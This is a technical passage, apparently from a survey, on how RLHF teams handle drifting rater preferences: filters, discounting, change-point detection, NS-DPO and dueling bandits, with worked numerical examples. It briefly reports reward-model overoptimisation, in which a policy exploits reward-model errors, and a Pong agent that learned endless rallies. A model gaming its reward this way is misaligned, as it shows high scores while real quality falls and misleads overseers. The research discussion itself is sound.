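A filter updates an estimate as each batch arrives. Suppose a team tracks the weight on length over a long series of weekly batches. The team assumes that the weight moves by a random step each week with a variance of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02). Each batch's own estimate has a variance of 0.04 (a standard error of 0.20).

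The update is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (batch estimate − old estimate).

The gain K is the share of the gap that the filter closes. If P is the variance of the team's uncertainty just before a new batch, the best gain is P/(P + 0.04). The batch reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)P, and the following week's random step adds 0.0004. In a long series these two effects balance:

P = (1 − K)P + 0.0004.

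Solving the two equations gives P ≈ 0.0042 and K ≈ 0.095. If the old estimate is 0.10 and a new batch gives 0.50, the filter raises the estimate only to 0.138.

This is the same as exponential weighting, because the updates give the newest batch a weight of 0.095, the one before it 0.095 × 0.905, the one before that 0.095 × 0.905², and so on. The discount factor γ is therefore 1 − K, or about 0.905. A batch from ten weeks ago still has 37% of the newest batch's weight. Developers can also apply such weights directly to a reward model's training loss.

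The filter cuts the random error from 0.20 to about 0.045, as much as averaging 20 batches would. But it lags when the drift is steady. If the true weight rises by 0.02 every week, the gap between truth and estimate settles where each update closes exactly one week's drift:

gap = (1 − K) × (gap + 0.02), so gap = 0.02 × (1 − K)/K ≈ 0.19.

The estimate is then about nine and a half weeks out of date. The original example has only 21 batches, too few for the gap to reach its full size. Even so, a filter that gave the first batch full weight and then updated optimally would on average estimate about 0.25 in week 20, when the true weight is 0.40.

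The filter lags even though the assumed steps are as large as the real ones, because random steps partly cancel. A random walk with weekly steps of 0.02 typically moves about 0.09 in 20 weeks, whereas a steady drift at the same rate moves 0.40. The filter therefore treats most of a persistent rise as noise. A gain of 0.28 would halve the typical error for this drift to about 0.10, but a team would have to suspect a steady drift before choosing it.

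### Removing the lag with a trend

The filter can keep up with a steady drift if it also estimates the weekly change. Each week the team then

1. predicts the new weight as the old weight plus the estimated weekly change
2. finds the difference between the batch estimate and this prediction
3. adds 0.18 of the difference to the predicted weight
4. adds 0.009 of the difference to the estimated weekly change.

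These two gains come from using the same γ of 0.905 to fit a straight line to the batches instead of a constant. If the predictions lag behind the raters, the differences are positive on average, so the estimated weekly change keeps growing until it settles at 0.02, when the lag is gone.

In a long series with a steady drift, three ways of estimating the latest weight compare as follows:

| Method | Average lag | Random error | Typical total error |
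|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch alone | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random-walk filter | 0.19 | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| Filter with a trend | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The plain filter's estimates are much smoother here than estimates from the latest batch alone, but no more accurate. Smoothness is therefore weak evidence that a team has found the current preference.

Fitting a trend causes its own errors when the drift stops. If raters suddenly hold their standard steady, the estimate keeps rising and is about 0.07 too high ten weeks later. The trend also takes time to estimate. In the original 21-week series, an unweighted straight line through all the batches would give the right weight for week 20 on average, with a standard error of about 0.08.

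For past weeks, a team can avoid much of the lag without modeling a trend by running the calculation backwards as well as forwards, so that later batches also inform each estimate. Statisticians call this smoothing. Like the kernel method, it is limited in the final week because there are no later batches to use.

### Finding sudden changes

New guidelines can change raters' judgments suddenly. Suppose the weight on length jumps from 0 to 0.40 at the start of week 10. The random-walk filter's estimate would take about seven weeks to rise halfway. A kernel with a five-week bandwidth would spread the jump over earlier and later weeks, estimating a weight of about 0.19 in week 9, before any rater had seen the new guidelines.

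If the team knows the date of a change, it can fit separate weights before and after. The difference of 0.40 would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the change would be clear. Meta, for example, knew when it had changed its guidelines to curb emojis. Change-point detection is for changes whose dates nobody recorded, such as a vendor retraining its staff or moving work to another office.

Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, divide a series into segments and fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each. They choose the division that minimises

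total loss within the segments + c × number of segments.

Without the penalty c, adding segments would never worsen the fit. Trying every possible division would take too long, so the algorithm finds the best division of the first few comparisons and reuses it as it extends the series. A second step searches again around each change to locate it more precisely.

With high probability, the method provably finds the right number of changes and places them accurately, as long as the changes are large enough and far enough apart. If any pair of items can be compared, the number of comparisons between changes, multiplied by the square of the smallest jump, must exceed a threshold that grows with the number of changes and the square of the number of items. A jump half as large therefore needs four times as many comparisons.

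In four simulated settings with 10 to 100 items, the method found the right number of changes in all 100 trials. Its least accurate estimate of when a change happened in each trial was off by 9 to 13 comparisons on average. But the simulated changes were drastic. At the start, the best item beat the worst 90% of the time, and some changes reversed the whole ranking. A shift from preferring the longer answer 50% of the time to 60% would be much harder to detect.

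Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, let features contribute to each item's score, which is closer to what a reward model needs. Both the feature weights and the items' own scores can jump at each change point. Han and Lee choose the segments by minimum description length, which selects the model that gives the shortest encoding of the data. Describing an extra segment takes space, so the method adds one only if it improves the fit enough to shorten the encoding overall, and the team doesn't have to set a penalty by hand.

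In simulations with five features, this method found the right number of changes in 96 to 98% of trials, compared with 60 to 95% for the method of Li and colleagues, which cannot use the features. In simulations without features, the rates were 96 to 100% and 69 to 93%, respectively. Han and Lee suggest that the older method is difficult to tune when there are few comparisons. That method had a perfect record in the earlier tests, so such results depend heavily on which changes researchers simulate.

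To model rater drift, a developer could keep the items' scores fixed and let only the feature weights change suddenly. With 50 items and 5 features, this would reduce the number of free parameters in each segment from 54 in Han and Lee's model to 5. That should make smaller changes detectable, although neither paper tests this.

Matching the detected dates to known events is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both papers analysed the same 36 seasons of basketball. The older method found seven changes and the newer one found nine, yet both groups of researchers could explain their dates with famous players and championships. A team looking back over a year of annotation would also find some staffing change or model release near almost any date, so it should list the events that might have changed judgments before it looks at the results.

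A change-point model can also fit a sudden change to gradual drift. In the running example, the average weight is 0.09 in weeks 0 to 9 and 0.30 in weeks 10 to 20. A model with one change would fit those two levels and miss the rise within each half. Comparing this model with a straight line on held-out batches would help show which fits better, but 100 comparisons a week may be too few to tell.

### Choosing a target from the path

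All these methods estimate past preferences over time, such as the weight raters put on length in each week from 0 to 20. A reward model that scores new outputs needs a single weight, so someone still has to decide what that weight should be.

The developer can take the latest preference from the end of the path, where the estimates are least certain, or average the weekly values to get a time average. Estimating a stable preference still requires an independent source, because comparisons don't determine the path's level.

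The cause of a change can help decide which part of the path to prefer. If the path jumps because the developer rewrote the guidelines, the standard after the jump is probably the intended one. If the path drifts slowly and nobody asked for the change, there is no such reason to prefer its end.

A trend can also be extended to train for future preferences, since a policy in training now may not reach users for months. The straight line through the 21 batches would forecast a weight of 0.60 in week 30, with a standard error of about 0.15. Using that weight would reward length more than the raters ever had. A random walk would forecast no change from its latest estimate, which seems the safer default unless there is good reason to expect the drift to continue.

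### Reward models that take recent judgments as input

Some newer reward models adapt to recent feedback instead of estimating how preferences move over time. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) describes a scorer that keeps updating as preferences shift. To test it, the researchers introduced a new dataset every 500 training steps, starting with general instructions, followed by mathematics problems, reasoning questions and casual conversation. At first the scores for some pairs of datasets rose and fell together, probably because their content was similar, but they separated once the scorer received negative feedback. The test shows that the scorer can follow a change, but because the material changed along with the preferences, it does not show what would happen if raters began to judge the same outputs differently.

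*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a reward model that takes a few of a person's judgments as part of its input and predicts that person's next choice without retraining. A developer could use the same design to follow drift by supplying the panel's most recent judgments. The number of judgments would act like a bandwidth, since too few would make the predictions noisy and too many would include judgments made under old standards.

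Sun and colleagues prove that a simple version of this model can stay wrong even with unlimited judgments. It averages the feature differences between the two outputs in each pair, with signs set by which output the person chose, and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix. If length is the only feature and every pair differs by one unit, the average is tanh(w/2), where w is the person's true weight on length, and it levels off as w grows. With a multiplier that correctly recovers a weight of 0.40, the model would estimate a true weight of 4 as about 1.95. It would then predict that this person chooses the longer output 88% of the time, when the real figure is 98%.

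The paper describes this as a basic limit of binary choices, but the proof covers only one layer of a simplified transformer. In the length example, a model that could invert tanh would recover the weight exactly, as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit does. The error is tiny for weights between 0 and 0.40, so it would hardly affect the drift in the running example.

Their solution is to add response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In their theory, this removes the lasting error. However, response times may introduce a new bias when raters change over time. Raters who speed up with practice, or rush when tired, would seem to have stronger preferences even if their standards had stayed the same.

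## Giving older comparisons less weight or discarding them

A team can respond to drift by training mainly or only on recent comparisons, without modelling how preferences change. This works well when the team wants the reward model to match the raters' latest standard. If raters have drifted away from the standard the team wants, favoring recent comparisons makes the reward model worse, because the most biased judgments get the most influence.

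### Windows, discounts and the newest batch

A sliding window keeps the last m batches at full weight and drops the rest. An exponential discount keeps every batch but gives one that is k periods old a weight of γ^k, as the random-walk filter does with γ of about 0.905. With γ at 0.7, a ten-week-old batch counts 3% as much as the newest one. Using only the newest batch is the extreme case of both. These methods change only the weights in the training loss, and the only extra information they need is the date of each comparison.

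Down-weighting makes estimates noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size of a window is the number of comparisons in it. Discounting a long series of equal batches by a factor of γ per batch gives an effective sample size of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) batches, which is 19 when γ is 0.9, 5.7 when it is 0.7 and 3 when it is 0.5.

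A window of m batches and a discount of γ have the same effective sample size and the same average data age when m = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). The average age is (m − 1)/2 periods in the window and γ/(1 − γ) periods under the discount. For example, a window of 19 batches matches a discount of 0.9. Under a steady drift, their estimates lag equally far behind and are equally noisy.

After a sudden change in rater bias, a window gives full weight to any outdated comparisons it still contains, until it has moved past the change and contains none. A discount reduces their influence from the start but never quite removes it.

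These formulas assume that all batches are the same size. In *Llama 2*, the first batch held 0.4% of the comparisons, so it had little influence even without a discount. Keeping only the last batch would still have left nearly 250,000 comparisons but discarded more than 80% of the data.

### Setting the window or γ

The best window depends on how fast raters drift and how noisy each batch is. If preferences move by δ per batch and one batch's estimate has a standard error of s, the expected squared error against the latest preference is

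[δ(m − 1)/2]² + s²/m.

The first part is the lag, which grows with the window, and the second is the noise, which shrinks. The total is smallest when

m²(m − 1) = 2(s/δ)².

In the running length example, δ is 0.02 and s is 0.20, so the right-hand side is 200 and the best window is about 6 batches. The matching discount factor is about 0.71. If raters drifted half as fast, the best window would be about 10 batches. With the original drift rate but four times as many comparisons in each batch, it would be about 4.

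A team rarely knows δ in advance. The random-walk filter computes γ from an assumed size for the weekly steps, which may also be wrong. The team can instead choose γ as it would choose a bandwidth, by testing several values on later comparisons.

For this check, the share of choices predicted correctly can be useless. In the length example, any model with a positive weight on length predicts that raters will choose the longer output, so weights of 0.20 and 0.40 get the same score. The loss does distinguish them, but the difference is small. Changing from weighting all comparisons equally to a γ of 0.7 lowers the average loss on new comparisons by about 0.004, while the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of about 0.08 across comparisons. Reliably detecting an improvement that small takes about 7.84 × (0.08/0.004)², or roughly 3,000 held-out comparisons, which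 is more than the 2,100 the team collected in total.

### Old outputs and old standards

Developers have long had another reason to favour recent data, which is that the policy's outputs change. In their 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 labels and trained the reward model on them in a continuous loop. They wanted new labels to have enough weight once the total became large, because these "can represent a shift in distribution". They did not mention raters changing their standards, and probably meant a shift in the clips, since an agent that plays better reaches new parts of the game.

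In another of their experiments, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

Their buffer also excluded less of the run than its size suggests. The runs with human raters used 5,500 labels, so the buffer had dropped 2,500 by the end. But the program asked for labels less often as training went on, so the last 3,000 would cover more than four-fifths of the run. A window counted in labels can therefore span a long time, and a team worried about drift should define the window in weeks instead.

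Meta's more recent reports describe a similar focus on fresh outputs. For Llama 3, Meta restricted direct preference optimization (DPO), but not reward-model training, to the latest batches. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta dropped some comparisons from both based on strength of preference, not age. It kept pairs in which raters called one response "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar responses.

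Nie and colleagues likewise kept the old data for their reward models. Accuracy on static data from the whole period up to December 2024 rose from 65.2% for the September model to 74.6% for the December model.

For training the policy, though, they preferred recent prompts. They further trained the same version of the chat model on each of two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest model and one from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, training on the recent prompts raised a measure of active users' engagement by 10.6% relative to training on the older ones. Neither set included human judgments, so the gain isn't evidence that old judgments had gone out of date.

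The difference between relevance and correctness matters when a team decides which comparisons to discard. A comparison of two outputs from an old policy may be less relevant to the current one, but it is still correct if raters' standards have not changed. If they have, the label may be wrong by the latest standard, even if the outputs are still relevant.

### Discounting in direct preference optimization

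*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed method for discounting old preferences, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), which adds a discount to ordinary DPO.

DPO reads a reward off the policy itself. Apart from a term that cancels in comparisons, the implicit reward of output a for prompt x is

τ × log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)].

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the policy produces a, and π_ref(a|x) is the probability under the model from which training starts. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. An output therefore has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely. Let h be the implicit reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. The NS-DPO loss for a comparison made in period t is

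−γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h),

where T is the present. Comparisons from the last period before the present have a weight of 1, those from the period before that have a weight of γ, and so on. With γ at 1, this is ordinary DPO. Replacing h with r(chosen) − r(rejected) gives the same discount for an ordinary reward model.

The weight changes the size of a comparison's effect on the policy but not its direction. Son and colleagues start from a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards can differ in every period, but their loss fits only the present reward function. It treats each old comparison as if the rater had made it under today's standard, and limits the resulting error by giving that comparison little weight. The fitted reward therefore still lags somewhat whenever preferences keep changing.

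### The variation budget and the choice of γ

Son and colleagues do not assume that preferences drift smoothly. They assume only a variation budget B, an upper limit on the total change over the whole period:

‖θ(2) − θ(1)‖ + ‖θ(3) − θ(2)‖ + … + ‖θ(T) − θ(T − 1)‖ ≤ B.

θ(t) is the vector of weights for the best policy under the preferences of period t, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. In the length example, 20 weekly steps of 0.02 use up a budget of 0.40, as would a single jump from 0 to 0.40.

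Their theory then sets

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)),

where d is the number of weights. A larger budget means faster forgetting. With B at 0.40, one weight and 21 past batches (so T is 22), the formula gives a γ of about 0.87. The typical error against the latest weight would then be 0.12, compared with just under 0.10 at the best value, which is about 0.72. This is only an illustration, because the theory also requires the weights to sum to zero, and a single weight can do that only if it is zero.

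The formula is designed to make the error shrink at a certain rate as data accumulate, so it may not give the best γ for a particular project. It does not include the number of comparisons per period, although larger batches favour a lower γ. It also depends on the units of measurement. If the team measured length in units twice as large, the weights and the budget would both double and the formula would give a lower γ, even though the raters had not changed.

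### What the regret bound covers

The theory's main result concerns regret, which is how much expected reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for present preferences. It is a single figure for the finished policy, unlike the regret in online choice, which adds up over many rounds. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

d × √B × n^(−1/4),

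where n is the number of comparisons. With a fixed budget, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. Standard results for preferences that never change need only four times as much.

The proof splits the error in the estimated weights into a learning error, which comes from having limited data, and a tracking error, which comes from drift. These correspond to the noise and the lag in the window formula. It relies on five assumptions:

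- The log-probability of an output is a weighted sum of known features, up to a constant for each prompt, and both weights and features have a maximum size.
- The weights sum to zero, so that only one set of weights describes the best policy.
- The developer knows the variation budget.
- The starting model's outputs vary in every feature.
- The number of comparisons in each period stays between two fixed positive limits.

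A fully trained language model does not meet the first assumption, and few teams could meet the third.

The bound guarantees little when drift continues at a constant rate. Doubling the data collection period then doubles both the number of comparisons and the budget, which raises the bound by about 19%.

The regret bound also cannot hold for every drift that the assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay the same throughout data collection and then reverse just before the present. The reversal uses a fixed amount of the drift budget, so the bound shrinks towards zero as earlier comparisons accumulate. But those comparisons contain no information about the new preference, so the actual regret cannot shrink. The bound is more plausible when the change is spread fairly evenly over the period.

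### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated drifts, each over 100 periods:

| Material | First standard | Final standard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with eight features | One set of weights | Another set of weights | Gradual, over the middle third |
| Survey questions on global issues | Answers from the United States | Answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual, over the middle third |
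| UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset | PairRM, a reward model | ArmoRM, another reward model | Sudden, after 50, 65 or 80 periods |
| Prompts from a dataset on harmlessness | A score for helpfulness | A score for safety | Sudden or gradual |

Accuracy was the share of test pairs in which the policy's implicit reward ranked the preferred output higher. On the artificial data, NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window of 33 periods eventually reached about the same accuracy but needed more training steps. That window covered almost exactly the periods in which the final standard was stable. Longer windows included conflicting comparisons and did worse.

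The other tests used a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. On the survey questions, NS-DPO scored above 60%, while ordinary methods scored around 55%. On the gradual change from helpfulness to safety, it beat DPO by more than 10 points. The gaps were largest, at up to about 20 points, when the change was recent and had reversed most of the labels. With no drift, or with up to 70% of labels reversed on UltraFeedback, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO.

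The weights explain the largest gaps. If the standard reverses after 80 of 100 periods, 80% of the training labels are out of date, so ordinary training mostly teaches the model the old standard. A γ of 0.95 gives the last 20 periods 65% of the total weight, enough for the new standard to outweigh the old one.

The test conditions favoured discounting. In the gradual changes with published schedules, preferences had settled by the last third of the data, so the newest comparisons all followed one standard. For the change from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues also used the date of the change to set γ, giving comparisons from that date a weight of only about 1%. A team that knew the date could instead discard all earlier comparisons.

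They also tried adding the period to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, hoping the model would learn how preferences depend on time. On the survey questions, this did not really improve results over leaving the period out. The period is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it helps only if the model learns how time changes the value of particular answers. The model also had to apply this to period 101, which was not in the training data. Either difficulty could explain the failure, and the experiment does not separate them.

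The most important condition is the choice of test labels. In every test they came from the final standard, which made the newest standard correct by construction. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important. But on pairs where the old and new standards disagree, a policy that leads by 20 points under the new standard trails by 20 points under the old one. If the first standard had come from careful raters and the second from tired ones, the same experiment would have shown discounting making the policy worse.

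### The cost of discarding data when standards stay fixed

The opposite case appears in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which examined what happens when developers repeatedly collect new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The paper focused on overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, so that its scores rise while its real quality falls.

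They ran four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and supplied every label. The reward models they trained were much smaller, with 70 million parameters in the main comparison. In each round, they trained the reward model on

- only the newest comparisons,
- all comparisons collected so far, or
- a sample from every round, with the total kept at the size of one round.

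They then trained a policy from the same starting point and scored its outputs with the large model. Keeping all the comparisons gave the best results, especially when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. Using the sample worked slightly better than using only the newest comparisons. All three approaches did much better than a single round. With a single round, scores collapsed once the policy had moved far enough.

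The sample was the same size as the newest round but contained comparisons of different ages, and it did no worse than the newest round. Older comparisons were therefore about as useful as new ones here, even though they involved outputs from earlier policies. By the fourth round, the full dataset was four times as large as the sample, so its advantage came mainly from its size.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping one reward model from each round and averaging either their scores or their parameters. With the smallest reward models, averaging did not clearly improve on using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores worked nearly as well as keeping all the data. If the raters' standards had drifted, averaging would have mixed the old standards with the new ones.

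The large model's standard never changed, so no old label was out of date. The study therefore measures the harm from discarding data but not any benefit. That harm also depends on the amount of data. A team that discards three-quarters of 4,000 comparisons loses far more accuracy than one that still has 250,000 after discarding.

### When raters become more biased

Neither study covers a fixed true preference judged by raters who become steadily more biased, as in the length example, where their weight on length climbs to 0.40 while the stable weight is 0. Choice probabilities there stay fairly close to 50%, so every batch is about equally informative and a weighted fit comes out close to the weighted average of the weekly values. This gives

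average estimate = 0.40 − 0.02 × average age in weeks

standard error = 0.20 / √(effective number of batches).

For a γ of 0.9, the 21 weights sum to 8.91 and their squares to 5.20, so the effective number of batches is 8.91²/5.20, or 15.3. The average age is 6.4 weeks. The estimate is therefore 0.27 on average, which is 0.13 below the latest weight, and its standard error is 0.05. The typical error (the root mean square) against the latest weight combines the two:

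√(0.13² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.14.

The same steps give the other rows:

| Data used | Average age in weeks | Effective comparisons | Standard error | Typical error against the latest weight (0.40) | Bias against the stable weight (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 10 | 2,100 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| γ = 0.9 | 6.4 | 1,525 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| γ = 0.7 | 2.3 | 566 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
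| γ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 300 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Newest batch only | 0 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the team wants to estimate the latest weight, setting γ to 0.7 halves the error. Discounting older comparisons faster than that increases the error from noise more than it reduces the error from lag. Using only the newest batch is no more accurate than using all the data.

If the team wants the stable weight, giving more weight to recent data makes the estimate worse. On average, the estimate lies between the stable weight of 0 and the latest weight of 0.40, and discounting older comparisons moves it towards 0.40. This reduces the lag behind the raters but increases the bias against the stable weight by the same amount. Together with the extra noise from discounting, this raises the typical error against the stable weight from 0.20 with all the data to 0.36 with a γ of 0.7 and 0.45 with only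 the newest batch.

Training the policy magnifies the difference. In the idealised version of RLHF used earlier, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a weight of 0.20 raises the odds of an output that is one unit longer by a factor of about 7, and a weight of 0.40 raises them by a factor of about 55.

The usual check, testing the model on new comparisons, would not reveal the problem. The newest raters are the most biased, so a discounted model predicts their choices better, and a team that tunes γ on this test will choose a value that gives older comparisons less weight.

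The result reverses if raters start out biased and improve, as new raters might while learning to spot padding. If their weight on length falls from 0.40 to 0, the latest weight equals the stable weight, and a γ of 0.7 reduces the typical error relative to either one from 0.20 to 0.10.

Son and colleagues note that their method could also target a period other than the present by discounting comparisons according to their distance from it. In the original example, a discount of 0.7 that favours the earliest batches would give an average estimate of 0.05 and a typical error of 0.10 against the stable weight, half the error of using the first batch alone. But both approaches work only if the early raters were unbiased.

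### Weighting by something other than age

Discounting comparisons by age is crude because much of the information in them may still be valid. If only the raters' preference for length has changed, their old judgments of accuracy are as good as new ones, but discounting the old comparisons reduces the weight of the accuracy judgments too. A model that lets only the weight on length change over time can learn about quality from all the data.

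Discounting wastes the older judgments of any rater who has not changed. *PEARL* (2026) describes a method for forgetting selectively when only some users' preferences shift. In one test, 75% of simulated users moved to the opposite preferences over three rounds of training and then stayed there. By the tenth round, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a greedy alternative. The paper attributes this lead to the method's exploration while preferences were changing, so the result is weak evidence for selective forgetting. The researchers chose not to test drift that continues at a constant rate because they consider it unrealistic, since preferences eventually settle. If rater drift also settles, discounting tracks the latest standard better than the length example suggests, but it is no better at recovering a stable standard.

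Another approach is to weight comparisons by how useful they are for a chosen target dataset. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies this idea to reward models trained on preference data from mixed sources. If the target dataset came from an independent panel, comparisons that better matched the panel's standard would get more weight, whatever their date.

However, reweighting can only mix the standards that raters actually applied. In the length example, positive batch weights can produce any average weight on length from 0 to 0.40. If every rater had started with a weight of 0.10 on length and drifted upwards, no positive batch weights would bring the average down to 0. The team would have to estimate the remaining bias from the panel's judgments and subtract it.

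## Choosing comparisons online while preferences shift

A team that collects judgments continuously can use each answer to decide what raters should compare next. Dueling bandit algorithms do this, and some have guarantees that hold while preferences change. Most of these guarantees concern how well an algorithm tracks raters' current preferences, so they offer little protection when the change comes from rater bias.

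### The dueling bandit problem

In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list, learns which one a person prefers, and is penalized for picking poor options. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, give the example of tuning a search engine, where the options are ways of ranking documents and users' clicks on a mixture of two rankings indicate which they prefer. For a chatbot, the options could be ten candidate versions of the model.

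Let K be the number of options, T the number of rounds, and P_t(i, j) the probability that option i beats option j in round t. The penalty depends on how we define the best option. A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. A Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is an option's probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can differ. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. A is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 0.51, while B's is (0.49 + 1)/2, or about 0.75. If choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, the option with the highest score in that model wins by both definitions. A Borda winner always exists, but there may be no Condorcet winner when preferences form a cycle. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), this happens in MSLR-WEB10k, a dataset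 for ranking search results.

If the algorithm picks options a and b, and a* is the Condorcet winner, the penalty for the round is

[P_t(a*, a) + P_t(a*, b) − 1] / 2.

For example, if one pick is the best option and the other loses to it 60% of the time, the penalty is (0.50 + 0.60 − 1)/2 = 0.05. The maximum penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero only if both picks are as good as the best option, which usually means comparing that option with itself. Regret is the sum of the penalties over all rounds.

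Static regret compares the algorithm's picks with the single option that would have done best over the whole run. Dynamic regret compares them with the best option in each round. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) show in *ANACONDA* how much the two can differ. Suppose option 1 always wins in the first half of the run and option 2 always wins in the second. An algorithm that picks option 1 twice in every round has a static regret of about zero, because neither option is better overall. But its dynamic regret is 0.5 for every round of the second half, or 25,000 over a run of 100,000 rounds.

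### Counting changes or adding up their size

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may reverse in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much preferences change. One measure is the number of switches, which counts small and large changes equally. S, the number of stretches without a switch, is often easier to work with. Total variation, V, resembles the variation budget in NS-DPO, but it takes the largest change in any P_t(i, j) from each round to the next and adds these up.

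Total variation suits gradual drift better than the number of switches does. The drift in the running example has 20 switches, but its total variation is only about 0.10 for two outputs that differ in length by one unit.

The number of preference switches and the total variation can both exaggerate how hard the problem is. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example in which option 1 has a 55% chance of beating each of the other two options in every round, while options 2 and 3 take turns beating each other. Both measures are about T, the number of rounds, even though option 1 is always the best. They therefore also use a measure that counts only changes in which option is best.

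### Two sets of weights

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two copies of a standard bandit algorithm, one for each side of the comparison. Each copy keeps a weight for every option, and all weights start at 1. In each round,

1. each copy picks an option at random, usually in proportion to the weights but occasionally with equal chances for all options
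2. a person compares the two picks
3. the copy whose option won gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0
4. each copy divides its reward by the probability with which it made its pick, then raises the weight of that option accordingly.

The division in the last step makes up for the rounds in which the copy did not try an option. If a copy picks an option 1% of the time, a win for that option counts as 100 wins. The algorithm also adds a small bonus to every option's estimated reward, and the bonus is larger for options it rarely picks.

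This version, DEX3.P, has a guarantee for static regret. For dynamic regret, Saha and Gupta change one line to make DEX3.S, which also gives each option a small share of the total weight, roughly 1/T, after every update. Without this share, an option that had lost for thousands of rounds could have so little weight that it would recover very slowly once raters came to prefer it.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

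static regret: √(KT)

dynamic regret: √(SKT).

The dynamic bound holds only if the team knows S in advance, because S determines how much each judgment changes the weights. If the team doesn't know S, the bound becomes S√(KT).

### An example with ten options

Suppose there are 10 options and 100,000 rounds, split into 10 stretches of 10,000 rounds, and preferences stay the same within each stretch. The static bound is √(10 × 100,000) = 1,000, and the dynamic bound is √(10 × 10 × 100,000), or about 3,200.

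A rough calculation shows where these figures come from. It takes about 1/g² comparisons to detect that an option trails the best one by g. If all the other options trail by 0.01, testing ten options takes about 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 comparisons, which is the whole run. Each round adds about 0.01 to the regret, for a total of about 1,000. The total is lower for larger gaps, which are quicker to detect, and for smaller gaps, which add less regret per round.

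With ten stretches, the algorithm has to restart every 10,000 rounds. The worst gap is then about 0.032, which takes a whole stretch to detect and adds about 316 to the regret. Over ten stretches, the total regret is about 3,200.

For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, the logarithmic factors multiply the static figure by about 6 and the dynamic one by about 17.5, giving roughly 6,000 and 55,000. Regret cannot exceed 50,000 in 100,000 rounds, so the dynamic bound guarantees nothing for a run this short, even before including any constants.

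When change is measured by total variation, V, the bound is (VK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), again for a team that knows V. If each of the nine switches in the example changed preferences by 0.10, V would be 0.9 and the bound would be about 4,500. Spreading the same total change evenly over every round would leave this bound unchanged, but S would be 100,000 and √(SKT) would exceed 300,000.

Saha and Gupta also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of either dynamic bound in every case. Their proof assumes at least three options. Between switches, one randomly chosen option beats all the others by a small margin, and the algorithm has to find the new best option after every switch. This is a worst case, and an algorithm can do better when one option is clearly better than the rest or the same option stays best after a switch.

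Their simulations suggest that the guarantees may not predict which algorithm works best in practice. An older algorithm called REX3 has only a static guarantee, but its dynamic regret was close to that of DEX3.S.

### Detecting a change and starting again

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, propose algorithms that restart, fully or partly, when the judgments suggest that preferences have changed. DEX3.S does not test for such changes.

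The Beat the Winner Reset algorithm keeps one option as the incumbent and the rest in a queue. Raters compare the incumbent with the next option in the queue until one of them reaches a target number of wins. The winner becomes the incumbent and the loser goes to the back of the queue. The target rises each time the incumbent wins and returns to its starting value when the incumbent loses. If the best option beats every other at least 60% of the time, the target is 67 wins in an incumbent's first match and 168 in its tenth. The longer matches make a long-standing incumbent hard to remove by chance.

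This algorithm is designed for low weak regret, which measures only how far the better of the two picks falls short of the best option. That makes sense when a user sees two answers and uses the better one. The algorithm does not require the number of rounds or changes as input, but its targets depend on the smallest gap between the best option and any other, which a team would rarely know. Its guarantee is also informative only for very long runs. In the ten-option example, with a smallest gap of 0.10, it allows up to 2.4 million rounds in which neither pick is the best option, far more than the 100,000 rounds in the run.

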